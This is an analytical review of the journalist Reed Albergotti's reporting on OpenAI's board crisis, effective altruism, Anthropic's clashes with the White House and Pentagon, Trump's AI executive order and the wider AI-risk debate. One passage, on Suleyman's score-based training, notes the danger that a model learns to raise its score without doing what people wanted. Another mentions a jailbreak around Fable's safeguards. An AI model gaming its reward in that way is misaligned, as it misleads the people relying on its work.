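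Hoffman had said publicly that he was stepping down to avoid the appearance of a conflict, since he had co-founded Inflection AI, a rival chatbot company. Albergotti's sources said Altman had insisted that he leave. Hoffman had played down his role at Inflection, telling people he had helped set it up largely for his co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman. Altman did not respond to Albergotti, and Hoffman declined to comment through a spokeswoman.

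Albergotti also reported that the board had shrunk from nine members to six, and that Altman had been trying to add more. Four of the six removed Altman, and the other two were Altman himself and Brockman. On a board of nine, the four would have needed a fifth vote for a majority, so Altman might have survived unless one of the departed directors had sided with them.

In "Reed's view", Albergotti argued that startups can be better off with a director who appears to have a conflict than with an inexperienced one. Hoffman had built companies and knew how to handle management disputes. He had little to gain from harming OpenAI, because Inflection's failure would barely have affected his wealth or reputation. Albergotti also thought it useful that Hoffman believed AI could help people, unlike directors such as Sutskever, who worried that it could threaten humanity. Albergotti wrote that Altman's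 return was possible, "maybe even likely", and Altman was back within days.

The former directors' explanations weaken parts of this argument. They testified that they removed Altman over a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. One of them, Helen Toner, had earlier said the issue was "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", as quoted in Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board*. When Altman returned, OpenAI agreed to an independent investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust, rather than concerns about product safety, had led to the firing. Hoffman's optimism about AI would therefore have done little to resolve the dispute.

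Hoffman's experience might have helped more. The directors explained themselves so poorly that OpenAI's staff were still asking what had happened after Altman came back, and a veteran of several boards might have warned them. But Albergotti's reporting points to a problem he didn't discuss. If Altman pushed Hoffman out, the chief executive was helping to choose his own supervisors, which is close to what the directors complained about. Hoffman's experience would then have been little use as a check on Altman, who could make him leave.

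### The effective altruism article

On 21 November, Albergotti and Louise Matsakis published an article on what effective altruism (EA) had to do with the crisis. Matsakis wrote its opinion section, so Albergotti shares responsibility for the reporting but not for her conclusions. The article described three of the six directors as having "deep ties" to EA: Toner, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo and the researcher Tasha McCauley. It also described the movement as having a "strange detachment from practical expertise".

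The article's best-known source was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had given millions to organisations linked to effective altruism (EA). Tallinn said the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them. The article described him as questioning the merits of running companies on the philosophy.

Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, replied the next day. He accepted that Toner and McCauley had deep ties to EA, and said Semafor was right to challenge OpenAI's earlier claim that no effective altruists sat on its board. He objected mainly to the article's case about D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. The article's evidence was that he had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, a major EA donor, sat on the board of Moskovitz's company Asana, and had voiced similar worries about AI. None of the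 long-time effective altruists Lovely asked considered D'Angelo one of them. Lovely also found 87 mentions of Toner, 24 of McCauley and none of D'Angelo on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site.

This objection seems right. Working with a donor and sharing a concern is weak evidence of deep ties, and without D'Angelo the article could attribute such ties to only two of the four directors who had removed Altman. Lovely also pointed out that two of the four, D'Angelo and Sutskever, held senior posts at multibillion-dollar companies they had co-founded. That weakens Matsakis's charge of detachment and Albergotti's suggestion two days earlier that the board was inexperienced.

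Another reader objected online to the article's use of Tallinn, arguing that Tallinn had said voluntary arrangements were not enough, which many people worried about AI already believed, and had not turned against EA. That distinction is valid, though Tallinn did tie his criticism to schemes "motivated" by EA, and the article quoted him so readers could judge for themselves. The reader also challenged the claim that the board had not consulted lawyers or a communications firm. That claim rested on a tweet about a Wall Street Journal article that, according to the reader, mentioned neither.

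Lovely's last complaint was that the article did not disclose Sam Bankman-Fried's former stake in Semafor, though it noted that he had backed a prediction market Tallinn cited. Semafor had replaced his money by then, but a sentence of disclosure would have been easy to add, and readers had more reason to know about the stake than about the prediction market.

Semafor seems to have come closest to a correction in a later article, *OpenAI staff uneasy after Sam Altman's return*. In it, a person familiar with the negotiations said that risks posed by OpenAI's technology were not why the board had fired Altman. That left much less reason to blame a movement known for worrying about those risks.

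## Anthropic, Washington and his views on AI risk and regulation

### Anthropic and the state AI laws

By 2025 the dispute over how much to fear AI had reached national politics, with Anthropic at its centre. On 30 May, Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that the company was lobbying members of Congress to vote against a bill that would preempt state AI laws, preventing states from making their own. States had enacted about 100 AI laws in 2024.

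Two people familiar with the matter told Albergotti about the lobbying. Only one of them described a White House meeting at which officials complained about the lobbying and about Anthropic's hiring of former Biden administration staff. Officials also disliked a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Anthropic declined to comment, but Albergotti named two members of its policy staff who had worked for Republicans.

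Anthropic's public position soon matched Semafor's main claim. According to Axios' *New AI battle*, the company called the proposed ten-year moratorium on state laws "too blunt" and, after the moratorium failed, endorsed a major AI bill in California. This confirms that Anthropic opposed preemption, but not that it lobbied members of Congress privately. Semafor's headline went further than the evidence, because the moratorium was one proposal in the negotiations over a much larger bill, and opposing it did not mean Anthropic opposed the rest.

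In "Reed's view", Albergotti wrote that the lobbying probably wouldn't make much difference, because preemption already faced high hurdles in Congress and the courts. He thought Anthropic would have done better to influence Trump's executive orders. But he thought the strategy might be smart in the long run, because it could attract researchers and leave the company well placed under the next president. He was right that preemption faced high hurdles, though Anthropic's lobbying may have been one of them.

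Under "Room for Disagreement", Albergotti quoted the American Civil Liberties Union, which had called Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order a "grave mistake". That criticism concerned a different issue and did not address Albergotti's argument.

### Limits on surveillance

Albergotti's second scoop, *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (September 2025), reported that Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement. Its usage policy prohibited domestic surveillance, which limited what the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could do with its Claude models.

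He attributed this to two senior officials who spoke on condition of anonymity. That description is more informative than "people familiar with the matter" because readers can see that both sources worked for the side that was angry. Anthropic declined to comment, and Albergotti quoted no contractor.

The officials worried that Anthropic was enforcing its rules selectively, based on its politics. Albergotti gave no example of a customer who had been treated better, and he noted that the policy had long been in effect. The officials' complaint about vague wording was stronger, because Anthropic did not define domestic surveillance in a law enforcement context. OpenAI prohibited only "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which seems to leave room for lawful police work. Some contractors could not easily switch, because Claude was in some cases the only leading model cleared for top-secret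 work.

Other outlets, including eWeek in *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation* and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), later repeated the story and credited Semafor, but added no evidence for it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was better evidence. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing four AI labs to allow "all lawful purposes", and that Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

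Albergotti leaned towards the officials' view. He pointed out that an agency that has bought Microsoft Office can list weapons in Excel as freely as pencils. The comparison explains why buyers were annoyed, but it is a weak guide to what a seller should do. Excel stores a list of suspects that somebody has drawn up, while an AI model could read a million messages and draw up the list itself. Using the model is closer to hiring an analyst, who can refuse work. The article had no "Room for Disagreement" section, where somebody might have made this point. Albergotti's warning that Anthropic's politics could eventually hurt its government business proved correct within months.

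### Who stopped the executive order?

On 21 May 2026, Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI hours before the ceremony. Albergotti reported in Semafor that day, citing people familiar with the matter, that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the venture capitalist David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, had persuaded the White House to drop it. He wrote that they did this by appealing to members of the National Economic Council and the vice president's staff who were accelerationists, meaning they wanted AI developed fast and with little regulation.

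Trump's draft AI order would have given the government up to 90 days of access to the most powerful models before release. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) explains that the draft was a response to concern about Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding security flaws. Albergotti also reported, citing one person, that OpenAI supported the order.

Musk called a similar account in the Washington Post false. He wrote that he still didn't know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said Zuckerberg had also talked to Trump only afterwards.

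Sources told Axios that all three men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, before the cancellation, but one source said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*). Politico's account centred on Sacks, who had seemed to support the order. The night before the planned signing, he began to worry that a voluntary review could become mandatory, and in the morning he called Trump without warning the staff. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) also gave Sacks a key role, along with Zuckerberg.

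The evidence is therefore strongest for Sacks and weakest for Musk. Semafor's headline, "Musk, Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order", named the two men whose involvement is in dispute and left out Sacks. The agreement among several outlets also adds less support than it seems to, because their unnamed sources may have been the same few officials. Trump's own explanation, that he disliked parts of the order and feared losing America's lead over China, fits either version, since he could have held those views already or heard them on the phone that morning.

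"Derail" was also too strong, because Trump signed an order on 2 June, twelve days later. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, described the shelved draft as nearly identical to the signed order, while SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) called the signed text narrower. The clearest change was the access period, which fell from 90 days to 30, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Technology companies had reportedly wanted 14 days.

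The Washington Times (2026) highlighted a clause that rules out any licensing requirement, but the draft had contained a similar one. Federal agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary system (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). Albergotti wrote in his opening sentence that the plans were "on hold", which has proved more accurate than the headline.

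### "Aren't faking it"

Albergotti set out his own view of the dispute most fully in a column of 17 October 2025. That week Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, had published a speech about the dangers of AI, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. Clark (2025) argued that developers can neither fully explain nor predict what happens inside their systems, and that this is frightening whether or not the systems are self-aware. Sacks, then at the White House, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company shapes the rules to its own advantage.

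Albergotti (2025) replied in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". His evidence was his long experience of "weighing corporate BS", which readers can't verify. Even if he was right, their sincerity answers only half of Sacks's charge, because people can believe in a danger and still profit from rules that burden their rivals. Axios noted that Sacks and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy technology circles themselves.

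Albergotti reasoned that if both sides meant what they said, they must disagree about the technology. He explained the disagreement with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation in the 1980s that some things adults find difficult, such as board games, are easier for computers than things toddlers do, such as walking and recognising objects. Albergotti used the idea more loosely, arguing that AI might help cure cancer and still make basic mistakes, so it would need human supervision for most tasks "for the foreseeable future".

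Sacks welcomed this because he saw it as steady progress without catastrophe or mass unemployment. Clark thought it was too early to relax, because AI might learn to improve itself and then advance much faster. He compared AI to something people grow rather than make: "We are growing extremely powerful systems that we do not fully understand."

Albergotti did not say which of them was right. He wrote that models might keep getting more capable without becoming reliable at simple tasks, in which case researchers would concentrate on making them more predictable and on interpretability, the effort to understand what goes on inside a model. If the researchers succeeded, the result would be "a fundamentally different and much safer kind of AI". If they failed, Anthropic and similar companies would have to decide whether to keep spending billions on something they could not fully control.

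The objections Albergotti printed came from two people who worry about AI more than he does. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, agreed that Anthropic's employees were sincere but thought this made the company hypocritical. He accused it of "tractability washing", or making the problem look manageable by working on it: "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI." Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and was debating Shapira, thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the problem but needed a different approach to government. He added that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

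Shapira's objection to the column is the more serious one. Albergotti treated whether to keep building as a decision to be made after researchers had tried and failed, but Shapira argued that Anthropic had already made it.

### The forecast a year later

Albergotti's contrast between hard and simple tasks still described AI fairly well in late 2026. In October, an internal Claude model found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT, a famous logic problem, without human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. That month, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about a third of one nonprofit's questions on how to vote, NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive during part of the test.

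His forecast about supervision is holding up less well. In May 2026 he reported that Google's Antigravity 2.0 could build an operating system autonomously for less than $1,000, work that would once have taken teams of engineers months. In July, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by the programmer Jarred Sumner, described how one engineer supervising Claude had translated about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. A person was still in charge, so the forecast was literally correct, but nobody can check half a million lines closely in that time, so the supervisor has to rely on automated tests and look at what fails.

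The evidence favours Clark on whether AI is speeding up its own development. In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. People still direct that research, so AI is not yet improving itself unaided, but Sacks's picture of gradual progress looks weaker than it did.

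Interpretability has not kept up. In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that his team was shifting towards tools that would be useful sooner. The labs are now close to the second of Albergotti's futures, and Anthropic has so far responded by continuing to build and asking for rules that slow everyone. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

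### An avoidable fight?

In June 2026 the White House restricted access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, to US citizens. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos that Anthropic had just released to the public. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users. On 13 June, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials had acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos.

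Albergotti had one source for the claim of Chinese access, and could not say which group was involved or how it got in. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their talks. Sacks publicly gave a different reason, saying Amodei had refused to fix a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Both reasons may have played a part, but one unnamed source is not enough evidence for the China claim.

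Four days later, Albergotti argued in a Semafor column that "none of this is necessary". He saw Anthropic as a startup heading for a stock market listing at about $1 trillion, not an enemy of the administration's economic goals, and thought its mistake was how it talked. Amodei's warnings about jobs had sounded like fearmongering. The company had fought the Pentagon over mass surveillance of Americans, which the military had no legal authority to conduct anyway. It had also praised Fable's safety testing so highly that the jailbreak surprised the government. Albergotti wrote that a compromise "was there for the taking" each time.

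His reporting on the executive order gives this some support. He had written that the White House let OpenAI pursue state-level AI regulation, although officials had resented Anthropic for defending the states' right to regulate. This suggests that a company on friendlier terms with the White House had more freedom to disagree with it.

But Anthropic had already tried to play down its differences with Trump. In October 2025, Amodei published a long post that stressed where the company agreed with him and recalled a friendly meeting between them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025). Four months later, the Pentagon was threatening to cut the company off.

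The argument about surveillance also counts against Albergotti. If the military could not lawfully spy on Americans en masse, a contract forbidding it would have placed no new limit on the Pentagon, yet the Pentagon refused. Anthropic had reason to want the promise in writing, since laws change and governments interpret them loosely. Albergotti did not mention autonomous weapons, the other half of the dispute, in his column. By then the Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" for refusing to allow its models in such weapons, as Semafor's *Anthropic comes to Washington to meet White House officials* (2026) reports.

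In August a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

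The California decision suggests that Albergotti was right that Anthropic's statements brought on the punishment, but that he blamed the wrong party. Under the appeals court's reasoning, tone hardly matters, because Anthropic would have had just as much influence over its models if it had been more polite. Neither ruling existed when he wrote, but the dispute over contract terms was already public, and he gave it too little weight.

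### What he asked the people building AI

Albergotti's best interview on risk is with Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, from November 2025. Suleyman told him that accelerating no matter what would be "a crazy suicide mission" and that Microsoft would give up some capability to keep people in control. In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), Albergotti judged this concern genuine and connected it to Microsoft's business. He wrote that customers would happily settle for average intelligence with superhuman reliability, but "if it were predictable, it wouldn't be powerful."

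When they spoke again in June 2026, Suleyman was trying to catch up with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Semafor's *Microsoft's AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played* covers costs, custom chips and Microsoft's decision to cut some employees off from Anthropic's coding tool. It does not address whether Microsoft had given up any capability for the sake of control.

Suleyman described turning messy office work into "something that has a score", so that models could practise it like a game. A known danger of this method is that a model learns to raise its score without doing what people wanted. Albergotti printed the description but did not raise this danger, and turned instead to whether the products would sell.

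His May interview with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was similar. Hassabis had just told an audience that humanity stood at "the foothills of the singularity", which usually means the point at which AI advances too fast for anyone to foresee the results. In Semafor's *Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we're at the foothills of the singularity*, he defines it as "the era that we're in", and the conversation turns to agents, self-driving cars and drug discovery. Hassabis told another interviewer that week that society had only a few years to prepare for AI as capable as people, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). Albergotti may have asked about this and cut the answer, but his readers learned much more about Google's products than about the risks Hassabis sees.

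"Future Proof" gives him more time for such follow-up questions, though a Google product sponsors it. Katz says the show runs on video as well as audio.

### Has his position moved?

Albergotti's views were never close to those of people who expect AI to destroy humanity. In 2023 he cited Reid Hoffman's optimism about AI as a reason to want Hoffman on OpenAI's board. He came nearest to their concerns in autumn 2025, when he defended Anthropic's sincerity and left open whether Clark was right. By spring 2026 he was writing that AI had become so useful, relative to its risks, that companies had "already lost control" of it at work. Six months earlier he had argued that AI's unpredictability was slowing adoption.

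His tone towards the warnings has since hardened. In September 2026, *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* (Albergotti, 2026) cautioned against "blindly believing" advocates who say AI could kill us. He thought such belief distracted people from real risks, such as economic or social upheaval as AI changes how they work and communicate.

That is a change of emphasis more than a reversal, since Albergotti had vouched for Anthropic's honesty but never for its predictions. But it is somewhat inconsistent with his June column, where he listed Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs among Anthropic's mistakes. In that forecast, Amodei was warning of economic upheaval, the risk Albergotti now wanted people to notice. Amodei has warned loudly about both extinction and economic upheaval, which also counts against the idea that fear of extinction crowds out other worries.

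His views on regulation have been less clear. He has written about whether Anthropic's lobbying would work, whether agencies should accept a supplier's limits and how a company should talk to the White House. These are mostly questions of tactics, and his columns could leave readers unsure whether he thinks the government should be able to stop the release of a dangerous model.
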